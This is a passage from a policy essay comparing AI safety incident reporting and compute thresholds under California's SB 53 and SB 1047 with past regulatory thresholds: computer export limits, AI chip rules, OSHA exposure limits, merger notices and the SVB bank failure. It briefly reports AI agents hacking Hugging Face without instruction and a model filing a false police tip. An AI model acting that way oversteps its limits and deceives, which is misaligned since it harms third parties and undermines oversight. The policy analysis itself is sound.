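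### The wider definition that California gave up

SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers report within 72 hours if a covered model acted on its own, in ways no user had asked for, and this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The requirement would have applied even if no one was hurt. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

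| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025) | EU AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Incidents without death or injury | Yes, if they demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Property damage above $1 billion, or deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | Yes, including serious harm to property |
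| Before public release | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |

Wiener is probably right, since agents that hack a company nobody told them to hack fit the description well. Someone would still have had to decide whether the attack demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which is nearly the same judgment that SB 53's fourth meaning requires. SB 1047 had the same compute threshold, so it would not have covered the false tip from Haiku 4.5 either.

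With the veto, California lost the bill's definition and its requirements for yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. That estimate is a guess, but California returned to all three ideas in the autumn of 2026.

### California's response

Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The recommendations were to cover outside auditors working inside AI companies' labs, independent checks on their safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a new definition of critical safety incidents. The new definition would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported.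 LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before.

The order suggests that the governor's office thought SB 53's existing definition didn't cover the incidents, or at least that its coverage was too uncertain to rely on. The order didn't change SB 53, which only legislators can amend.

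The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the report recommends that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards, with independent testing through training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing their models. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) says officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a system itself.

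These proposals drop two of the three early assumptions. They include testing models during training, before any release, and widening the definition of an incident to cover events that injure no one. It is less clear whether they drop the third assumption, about size. The governor's office says that the standards should bind "all AI companies", which could mean abandoning the compute threshold or binding only the companies that SB 53 already covers.

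McCandlish has said that, according to the report, incidents like these were out of scope because of reliance on the compute threshold. The recommendations listed by the governor's office don't mention training compute, and neither does the executive order that commissioned the report. The claim is hard to reconcile with the state's own explanation of the Hugging Face case, which concerned the kind of incident, not the size of the model. The threshold probably excluded some of Anthropic's cases, but removing it would have made none of them clearly reportable, because the harm test would still have excluded them.

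### Lock-in or correction?

The incident definition doesn't look locked in. Newsom's order came about ten weeks after the attack, and the recommendations followed two months later. Resistance has also weakened. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but the company has since called for a stronger SB 53, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the attack as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. The White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. SB 53 lets California accept federal rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict.

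So far, though, California has only proposed a correction. Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the attack, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to make it effective sooner.

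The pressure to reconsider the definition of an incident came from a scandal, which arose because Hugging Face caught the intruding models and said so publicly. SB 53's yearly review played no part, since it covers the definitions of models and developers but not of incidents. If the models had entered a less watchful company, the definition might have gone unquestioned for much longer.

Liebowitz and Margolis's third and most serious kind of path dependence requires that a better option was feasible at the time. Legislators had a wider definition available when they wrote SB 53, but it may not have been politically feasible. KQED reports that Newsom signed SB 53 only after its supporters had softened it to overcome industry opposition, so a bill with the wider definition might have met another veto. The narrow definition was a concession needed to get a law passed, but by the autumn of 2026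 a law could have passed with fewer concessions.

The 10^26 threshold has faced no comparable pressure, partly because the harm test makes its effect hard to see. As long as the law ignores nearly every incident that injures nobody, it is hard to point to one that the state missed because the model was too small. That will change if California widens the incident definition but keeps the threshold. Training compute could then be the only reason a developer doesn't have to tell the state the next time a small model files a false police report.

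## What happened when export controls on computers used a performance limit?

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US limit on exporting fast computers. From 1991, exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above a set speed to many countries, and buyers often had to accept strict security conditions. The government raised the limit almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, and in 2006 it changed how it measured speed. In 2022 it applied a performance limit to exports of AI chips.

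### How the limit rose

Governments controlled these computers because engineers could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or find submarines. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports, and for seven years they worked from a list of about ten named machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study that the Commerce Department helped to fund, reports that manufacturers came to see the export decisions as arbitrary.

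In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its hardware without running a program. MTOPS measures speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations.

From 1996, the United States sorted countries into four groups. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a licence, while Iran and North Korea could buy almost none. A low-risk group that included South Korea and Poland had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Most of the argument was about the fourth group, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the general limit up to 1994 and the limit for this group after that.

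| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | A common definition to replace the list of named machines |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | To promote exports, as ordinary workstations were passing the old limit |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military | Computers up to 7,000 would be widely available within two years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Widely available computers had passed the 1996 limits |
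| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military | Rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Computers up to 28,000 would be widely on sale |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Advances in technology and the mass market |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be common |

Some of these changes took effect months after the government announced them. The limit grew about 1.9-fold a year on average, but very unevenly. The civilian limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose to 27 times that level through five increases in two and a half years. Goodman and colleagues had complained in 1995 that officials tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up.

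Ordinary computers were improving quickly. In 1999, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that now runs the controls, cited forecasts that 2,000 MTOPS computers would soon be available in the tens of thousands. McLoughlin and Fergusson told Congress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) that by 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Even the slowest of those ran at about 30 times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

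### A limit between two bounds

Goodman and his co-authors wanted to set the limit using a method others could check and repeat. They began with three conditions for having a limit at all. Some important military work must require fast computers, countries of concern must be capable of doing that work, and governments must be able to control who gets the computers.

The lower bound in Goodman and colleagues' method is the speed of the fastest computer that governments can't keep from a determined buyer. Officials can track a supercomputer that sells in small numbers to known customers, but not a model that many firms sell through many dealers. They considered each model's size, the number sold and how easily a buyer could add processors, and assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch. If a country of concern already had a faster computer, that computer's speed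 set the lower bound.

The upper bound is the lowest speed above the lower bound that an important military job requires. A higher limit would let countries of concern buy a computer good enough for that job. To find the speed a job requires, the team asked engineers for the slowest computer on which they could usefully do it, which was often much slower than the one they had.

In mid-1995, the lower bound was about 4,200 MTOPS. One group of military computing tasks, including radar imaging and the development of underwater sensors, started at about 7,000, and another, including weather forecasting, at about 10,000. A limit from 4,200 to 7,000 would have made sense, and one near 7,000 would have lasted longest.

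The Bureau of Export Administration used similar reasoning in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years and found many strategic uses for those at 10,000 and above. But its limit of 2,000 for military buyers was below the study's lower bound, so by the study's reasoning the limit was unenforceable from the start.

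The lower bound was rising quickly. The study expected it to reach about 7,600 in 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Each time the lower bound overtakes a group of jobs, the upper bound moves up to the next group. New uses can appear at the top of the performance range, but better software lets slower computers do the old jobs.

The bounds cross when no important job needs a computer above the lower bound. Suppose anyone can buy a computer of 16,000 MTOPS, and the most demanding military job needs 15,000. Any limit below 16,000 would burden sellers without stopping any buyer, and a limit of 16,000 or more would restrict only computers more powerful than any military job needs.

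Goodman and Wolcott, joined by Patrick Homer, repeated the exercise in 1998 in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It was getting hard to find a job that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably attempt, and that still needed a computer whose export could be controlled.

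The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, objected in *Export Controls* (1998) that the original study lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and hadn't assessed how countries of concern could use them. This is a fair criticism of the study's numbers, since the lower bound depends on guesses such as the two-year rule. It is a weaker criticism of the method, which at least shows which facts officials need to find out.

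### How Congress slowed the revisions

Critics of the looser limits could point to real cases. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and in 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute. That November, Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which made exporters notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the group of countries that included China and Russia. Four other agencies had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence.

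The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a report. Under the U.S. Code, the report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and how those uses would affect national security. The new figure could not take effect until 180 days after the report, a wait Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000.

The market outpaced the rule changes. The notification level rose to 12,500 on 14 August 2000, six months after the report to Congress (*Revisions to License Exception CTP*, 2000). Sixteen days later, President Clinton sent Congress another report proposing 28,000. An October rule with the same title gave 26 February 2001 as the date that figure would take effect, but Clinton announced a level of 85,000 in January.

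The act delayed revisions to the limits, but the government still raised them more often after 1997 than before. The waiting period applied only to the notification level, so the government could raise the licence limit for civilian buyers immediately. An exporter might therefore have to notify the government of a sale that no longer needed a licence.

The act may have done more to preserve the measure, because it named MTOPS. Clinton said in January 2001 that he would rather end the controls, since no meaningful standard was available, but that the law required him to keep them. In July 2002, Commerce Secretary Donald Evans wrote that replacing or eliminating MTOPS would require changing the law. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

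### The evidence behind the increases

Congress had asked for three kinds of justification, and GAO repeatedly found them inadequate. In *Export Controls* (2000), which covered the increase to 28,000, GAO counted 172 known military uses for computers up to the new limit. The president's report addressed 22 of them and didn't assess what would happen if Russia or China acquired computers for those uses. The Defense Department officials who wrote that part had taken their information from the 1998 study because, they said, they lacked the resources to do their own review.

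The increase to 190,000 began with a letter from a computer industry coalition. The president's report named ten companies that it said would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making one. Some of the others planned to wait until 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one. Commerce had not done its own study of foreign supply because, officials said, the industry had made its case informally.

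GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also found little sign that the old limit was losing companies much business. In 2001, Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15. Defense officials said that the new limit was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own needs, though.

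Officials were estimating the lower bound from industry forecasts and had largely stopped estimating the upper one. As a result, the limit was easy to raise, but nobody had established what the country was giving up by raising it. The errors would have been less serious if the bounds had already crossed. The State Department thought they had, because buyers could link smaller computers together.

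### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on one problem together. By 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the highest limit for China was 12,300. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about 20 of them would have added up to 70,000 MTOPS on paper. An exporter could sell each computer in the cluster without a licence, because the limit applied to individual machines.

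Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". But clusters were not perfect substitutes. They suited problems that divide into separate pieces, but did worse when every part of a calculation constantly needed results from the others. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. A performance limit could therefore still deny a country some computing capability, though much less than one would expect from the threshold.

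MTOPS had become a poor measure of single computers too. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a replacement called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States adopted it in April 2006, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The formula is

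APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where R is the peak rate at which each processor adds or multiplies 64-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second, and W is a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. A computer built from ordinary processors therefore counts for a third as much as an equally fast vector machine, which makes sense if buyers can easily get ordinary processors anyway.

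The new limit for China and Russia was an APP of 0.75, or 2.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary processors. The 32-processor server behind the 2002 increase could perform perhaps 0.13 trillion, so the limit for ordinary processors rose roughly twentyfold with the new formula. Buyers could still build clusters by linking computers that were each below 0.75, but under APP the controls fell more heavily on machines that were hard to copy.

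The legal obstacle was smaller than Evans had suggested. The government adopted APP without an amendment to the 1998 act, whose text still refers to MTOPS. The duty to report to Congress also remained in force. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the APP limit, but the president's report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, a reprint of an official notice.

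### The AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it passed both a performance limit and a connection speed limit. The performance limit was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. The connection speed limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Connection speed determines how quickly a chip can exchange data with others during training.

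Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection speed is exactly 600. Officials evidently set both limits with this chip in mind.

Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, nearly the same chip with its connection speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 from its faster H100 in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so the slower connections did not prevent serious training.

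Commerce closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping connection speed from the test, so that any chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. Commerce also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring as little as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The density rule was meant to stop buyers from combining several small chips to match one large one, the same problem that clusters had caused for MTOPS. Another set of limits covered less powerful chips, starting at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

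| Nvidia chip | Score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Density | Covered by 2022 limits | Covered by 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 rule, with a score about 1% below 2,400 and a density a little below 3.2. This time, staying under the limit greatly reduced the chip's computing performance, and the H20's score is only about 15% of the H100's. But the H20 has faster memory than the original H100, which helps with running a trained model, and neither version of the rule measured memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, then said in July that it would grant one.

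Computer makers in the 1990s mostly lobbied for a higher limit, while Nvidia also redesigned its products to stay under the existing one. The Commerce Department could respond to the redesigns within a year because it wrote both chip rules and knew exactly which products it had missed.

### What carries over to training compute

The two-bound method carries over well to AI. The lower bound is the largest training run a developer could do without regulators noticing, and the upper bound is the compute needed to train a dangerous model. In the 1990s, the lower bound changed more than the upper bound. With AI, the upper bound is also falling quickly, as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

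Suppose a dangerous ability needed 10^26 operations at the start of 2024, and that this requirement falls threefold a year. Suppose also that regulators can't track training runs costing less than $1 million. At Clark's early-2024 prices, $1 million bought about 10^24 operations, and what it buys doubles every two years. The bounds start a hundredfold apart and meet after t years, when

10^26 / 3^t = 10^24 × 2^(t/2)

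This gives t ≈ 3.2, so the bounds would cross in early 2027, at about 3 × 10^24 operations. The starting figures are invented, but if the bounds started a thousandfold apart, they would cross only about 1.6 years later.

Crossing would defeat a ban on large training runs because such a ban, like the export limits, is meant to deny people something. It matters less for SB 53 or the EU AI Act, which mainly use compute to decide which developers and models to examine. Goodman and colleagues similarly noted that a low limit on computers could still be useful if it only prompted officials to look more closely at individual sales.

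Clusters undermined MTOPS limits because linking 1,000 small computers creates a fast machine that a speed limit on single computers doesn't cover. Training compute thresholds don't have this weakness, since a training run of 10^26 operations has the same total on any number of chips. The closest equivalent for AI is getting more from a model in ways the total doesn't count, such as letting it reason for longer.

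A developer could stop training at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under the 10^26 threshold, just as Nvidia stopped at 2,368 to stay under the chip limit. The developer has less reason to do so, because crossing the threshold brings a duty to report or publish, while an exporter that exceeds a chip limit may lose the Chinese market.

This difference in stakes may also explain why governments raised the MTOPS limit seven times in eight years but haven't changed either AI threshold. While the MTOPS limit was out of date, American companies risked losing sales, so they pressed for changes and supplied the evidence, some of which was wrong. French and German companies have complained about the 10^25 threshold, but it doesn't stop them from selling anything.

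The numerical limit on MTOPS was plainly not locked in. Whether the measure itself was locked in is less clear, because it stayed in use for more than five years after GAO reported that government experts and industry agreed it was outdated. The 1998 act discouraged officials from replacing it, and other countries used it too. But a Commerce advisory committee had examined three alternatives by 2000, and GAO found that none would solve the problem of clusters. For at least part of that time, MTOPS may have survived because nobody had a clearly better measure.

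## Why were some other safety and financial limits revised while others stayed frozen?

American law contains many numerical limits that officials chose early and on thin evidence. The export limit on fast computers rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, but most limits on chemicals in workplace air have not changed since 1971. Much of the difference comes from who could change each limit and what they had to prove first.

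### Workplace chemicals and the list of 1968

When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing standards without the usual hearings. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) reports that in 1971 the agency took about 400 exposure limits from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. Most of these limits protected against a chemical's immediate effects, not diseases that develop over years of low exposure. Congress had called it "essential that such standards be constantly improved".

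Changing a limit was much harder than adopting one. OSHA lowered the limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1, but the Supreme Court threw out the new limit in 1980. It held that OSHA must first show that workers face a significant risk at the existing limit. The Court gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a significant risk, and OSHA has used that figure as a guide since.

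By 1989, OSHA had issued individual standards for only 24 substances, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992). That year it tried to update the rest in bulk. It considered 428 substances, lowered the limits for 212, set first limits for 164, left 51 unchanged and raised one (OSHA, 1993). At the earlier pace of 24 substances in 18 years, the 376 new or lower limits would have taken about 280 years.

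OSHA discussed more than 2,000 studies, surveyed 5,700 firms and estimated that the new limits would prevent 683 deaths a year. Some companies sued because they thought the analysis was too general, and unions sued because they thought several limits were too weak. Together they challenged only 23 of the limits, but in July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. The court wanted OSHA to show how large the risk from each chemical was, and that each affected industry could meet and afford the new limit.

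OSHA then tried a smaller update. It picked 60 substances in 1995, cut the list to 20 and then to seven, researched those for several years, and issued no new limits. One reason was that companies had already voluntarily reduced exposure to some of the chemicals, and another was that finishing the analysis for the others would have taken too much of the agency's resources. OSHA has since set stricter limits for silica and beryllium, each through a separate rule.

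This is lock-in in the strict sense. A better option is known, because the hygienists kept updating their list and OSHA had written its own replacement. Even the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, supported an update in 2011. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, conceded that the limits were "out of date and not protective", according to *The truth that sickens and kills* in the trade magazine ISHN. But the courts require far more evidence for a new limit than anyone had to produce for the old one.

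### The Clean Air Act's 250 tons

Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has required a permit to build a factory or power station that could emit more than 250 tons a year of an air pollutant, or 100 tons in some industries. A separate operating permit program also uses a limit of 100 tons. Congress wrote these limits into the Act with pollutants like sulfur dioxide in mind, and for those pollutants the limits mostly cover large industrial sites.

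Carbon dioxide is emitted in far larger quantities, so the boiler in an ordinary large building can emit more than 250 tons. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began regulating greenhouse gases from cars in 2010, it concluded that the permit rules now covered those gases too. It expected applications for construction permits to rise from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and the number of sites needing operating permits to rise from under 15,000 to about 6 million. To avoid this, EPA set its own threshold for greenhouse gases at 100,000 tons, 400 times the figure in the Act.

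In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* that the agency had no power to rewrite the statutory thresholds. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, the majority agreed that the thresholds did not work for greenhouse gases. It dealt with this by reading "air pollutant" more narrowly, so that a site would not need a permit because of its greenhouse gas emissions alone.

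Although the old tonnage figures stayed frozen, the ruling did limited damage to EPA's program. EPA could still require greenhouse gas limits at sites that already needed a construction permit because of other pollutants. Those sites produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, and EPA's own threshold would have raised that share by only about 3 percentage points.

A Californian official who wanted to apply a different compute figure to a new kind of model would face a similar problem under SB 53, because the number is in the statute. The European Commission has explicit power to change its figure, so it would not need to reinterpret anything.

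### Merger notices and the yearly index

Companies planning a large merger must notify the US government and wait before completing it, so that officials can object. When Congress created this requirement in 1976, it generally applied to deals worth more than $15 million if the companies were big enough. A House committee expected about 150 mergers a year to qualify. The $15 million threshold then stayed the same for 24 years while prices tripled and the economy grew, and by 2000 the government was receiving nearly 5,000 notices a year.

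Congress raised the threshold to $50 million that year, which roughly made up for inflation since 1976. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to adjust it every year from 2005 in line with gross national product, a measure of the economy's size. The threshold fell slightly in 2010 and 2021, after recessions, without anyone having to argue for a stricter rule. It reached $133.9 million in 2026.

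The change in 2000 suited both companies, which wanted fewer filings, and officials, who wanted to spend less time on small deals. Congress also raised the fees for the largest mergers so that the agencies would not lose income from filings.

Indexing keeps a threshold in step with the economy, but it also preserves any mistake in the starting figure. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that after the increase to $50 million, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors of that size rose sharply. Officials have adjusted the threshold every year, but the formula includes no check on whether $50 million was the right starting point.

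### Air quality and the five-year review

The Clean Air Act also requires EPA to set limits for a few common pollutants in outdoor air, strict enough to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. EPA set the first limits in 1971. In 1977 Congress told it to review each one every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when setting these limits.

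The limit for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, has moved in both directions. EPA's first limit was 0.08 parts per million for all smog-forming oxidants, averaged over an hour. In 1979 EPA relaxed the limit to 0.12 and applied it to ozone alone. It switched to an eight-hour average of 0.08 in 1997, then lowered the limit to 0.075 in 2008 and 0.070 in 2015. The 1997 change was less strict than the drop from 0.12 to 0.08 suggests, because an eight-hour average smooths out short peaks and is therefore easier to keep below a given level than a one-hour average.

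EPA often missed the deadlines. By the end of 2025 it should have completed ten ozone reviews, but it had finished six. The delays were worse for lead. EPA set a limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter in 1978 and kept it for 30 years, despite growing evidence that much smaller amounts harmed children's brains. An environmental group sued over the overdue review in 2004, a court imposed a timetable, and EPA cut the limit to 0.15 in 2008. The legal duty to review limits helped mainly because outsiders could ask a court to enforce it.

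### Recombinant DNA and rules that loosened

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease, and in 1975 about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

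The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned a few kinds of experiment. There was no record of accidents to go on, so the guidelines were based on judgments about what might go wrong, and the levels were deliberately strict.

Evidence soon suggested that the limits on recombinant DNA research had been too strict. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested one of the feared scenarios directly. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

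NIH loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, and by the early 1980s researchers could do most such work under the lightest precautions. NIH's director could make these changes after consulting an advisory committee and inviting public comment. Congress had considered more than a dozen bills to put rules for this research into law but passed none. If it had passed one, each change might have needed another vote.

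The same flexibility could have been risky if the evidence had shown that the experiments were more dangerous than first thought. The guidelines formally bound only institutions with NIH funding, and many of the people advising on them were scientists who wanted to do the experiments. The evidence happened to support relaxing the rules, which also suited these scientists.

### The $50 billion line for banks

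After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses), liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can quickly sell), stress tests, and plans for an orderly failure. The Act included no calculation for the $50 billion threshold and did not index it. The Federal Reserve could vary the standards for banks above the threshold but could not exempt them from the core ones.

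Medium-sized banks lobbied to raise the $50 billion asset threshold. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate to raise it in 2015, when his bank had about $40 billion in assets. Barney Frank, for whom the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named, had said in 2014 that the threshold was too low. In 2015 he joined the board of Signature Bank, which later failed two days after SVB.

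In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. For banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, it let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*, the Fed could apply most of them only if doing so would promote financial stability or the bank's soundness. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories by size and other measures, such as foreign business and short-term borrowing. Silicon Valley Bank later fell into the category with the lightest requirements.

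SVB mainly served technology companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money raised from investors, and it put much of this into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and depositors began to withdraw their money. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. At the end of 2022, the bank had about $209 billion in assets and its parent company had about $212 billion. Both figures were more than four times the 2010 threshold but below the 2018 one.

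The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct in April. It first blamed SVB's managers, then supervisors who underestimated the bank's problems and were slow to make the bank fix them. Fourth, it blamed the looser rules that followed the 2018 law and a shift towards less assertive supervision. The table, drawn from the Federal Reserve's comparison, shows the requirements SVB would have faced under the earlier rules and what would have triggered each one.

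| Requirement | Earlier rules | Rules in force in March 2023 | Trigger under the earlier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stress test run by the Fed | 2020 | 2024 | $50 billion in assets |
| Stress tests run by the bank | Twice a year | None | $50 billion in assets |
| Internal liquidity test | Monthly | Quarterly, from mid-2022 | $50 billion in assets |
| Plan for the parent company's failure | From 2019 | None | $50 billion in assets |
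| Full liquidity coverage ratio | Yes | No | $10 billion in foreign exposure |
| Losses on bonds available for sale count against capital | Yes | No | $10 billion in foreign exposure |

#### Did the change contribute?

The internal liquidity tests applied to Silicon Valley Bank only from July 2022, and the bank then failed them repeatedly. Managers responded partly by switching to less cautious assumptions. If the bank had run those tests monthly since it passed $50 billion, supervisors might have seen the weakness years earlier, when it was cheaper to fix. A stress test in 2020 would also have come before most of the bank's growth.

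The liquidity coverage ratio compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the cash that would flow out in a bad month. The full version requires a ratio of at least 100%. Under that version, SVB's ratio would have been 82.6% at the end of February 2023, so it would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets. It would also have had to publish the ratio every quarter, and might have managed its money more carefully as a result.

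The lower standards seem to have affected supervision too. The Federal Reserve found that supervisors, in light of what policymakers had told them, did not want to appear to apply large-bank standards to smaller banks early. When the bank moved into the large-bank group in 2021, it got a long transition period and a new team of supervisors who needed time to assess it. A size threshold followed by a long transition period works badly for a bank that triples in size in two years.

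Those who doubt that the change mattered can point to the size of the run. If a shortfall of $14 billion left SVB at 82.6%, the full requirement R satisfies

R × (1 − 0.826) = $14 billion

so R was about $80 billion. SVB lost more than $40 billion on 9 March and expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. A bank that exactly met the rule would still have been far short of cash once the run began.

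The capital rule might not have saved SVB either. Counting the losses on bonds available for sale would have lowered its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the required 7%. Its larger losses, of about $15 billion, were on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, and neither version of the rules counted those. The Fed's standard stress scenarios in those years also assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so they would have missed the risk from rising rates that sank the bank, although SVB's own tests should have covered it.

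Supervisors also knew about many of the problems without the extra rules. They had 31 open warnings against SVB when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks, and the bank had breached its own interest-rate risk limits on and off since 2017. The Congressional Research Service (2023) noted that the enhanced rules cover a relatively narrow set of issues. The Fed conceded in its review that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in RegReport, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023), but thought they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

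The changes probably left SVB weaker and delayed the warnings, but it is much harder to show that the old rules would have saved it. The $50 billion threshold also mattered less than the debate suggests. The two strongest safeguards in the table would have applied because SVB had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure, which it might have reduced to avoid them. Under the old rules, a bank of the same size with less foreign business faced only a liquidity requirement set at about 70% of the full one, according to bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks*. SVB would have met a 70% requirement right up to its failure.

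Under Congress's new figure, the Fed could still have kept tougher standards for banks of SVB's size, but it chose not to. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, blames those decisions by the Fed's own board.

#### What happened to the line afterwards

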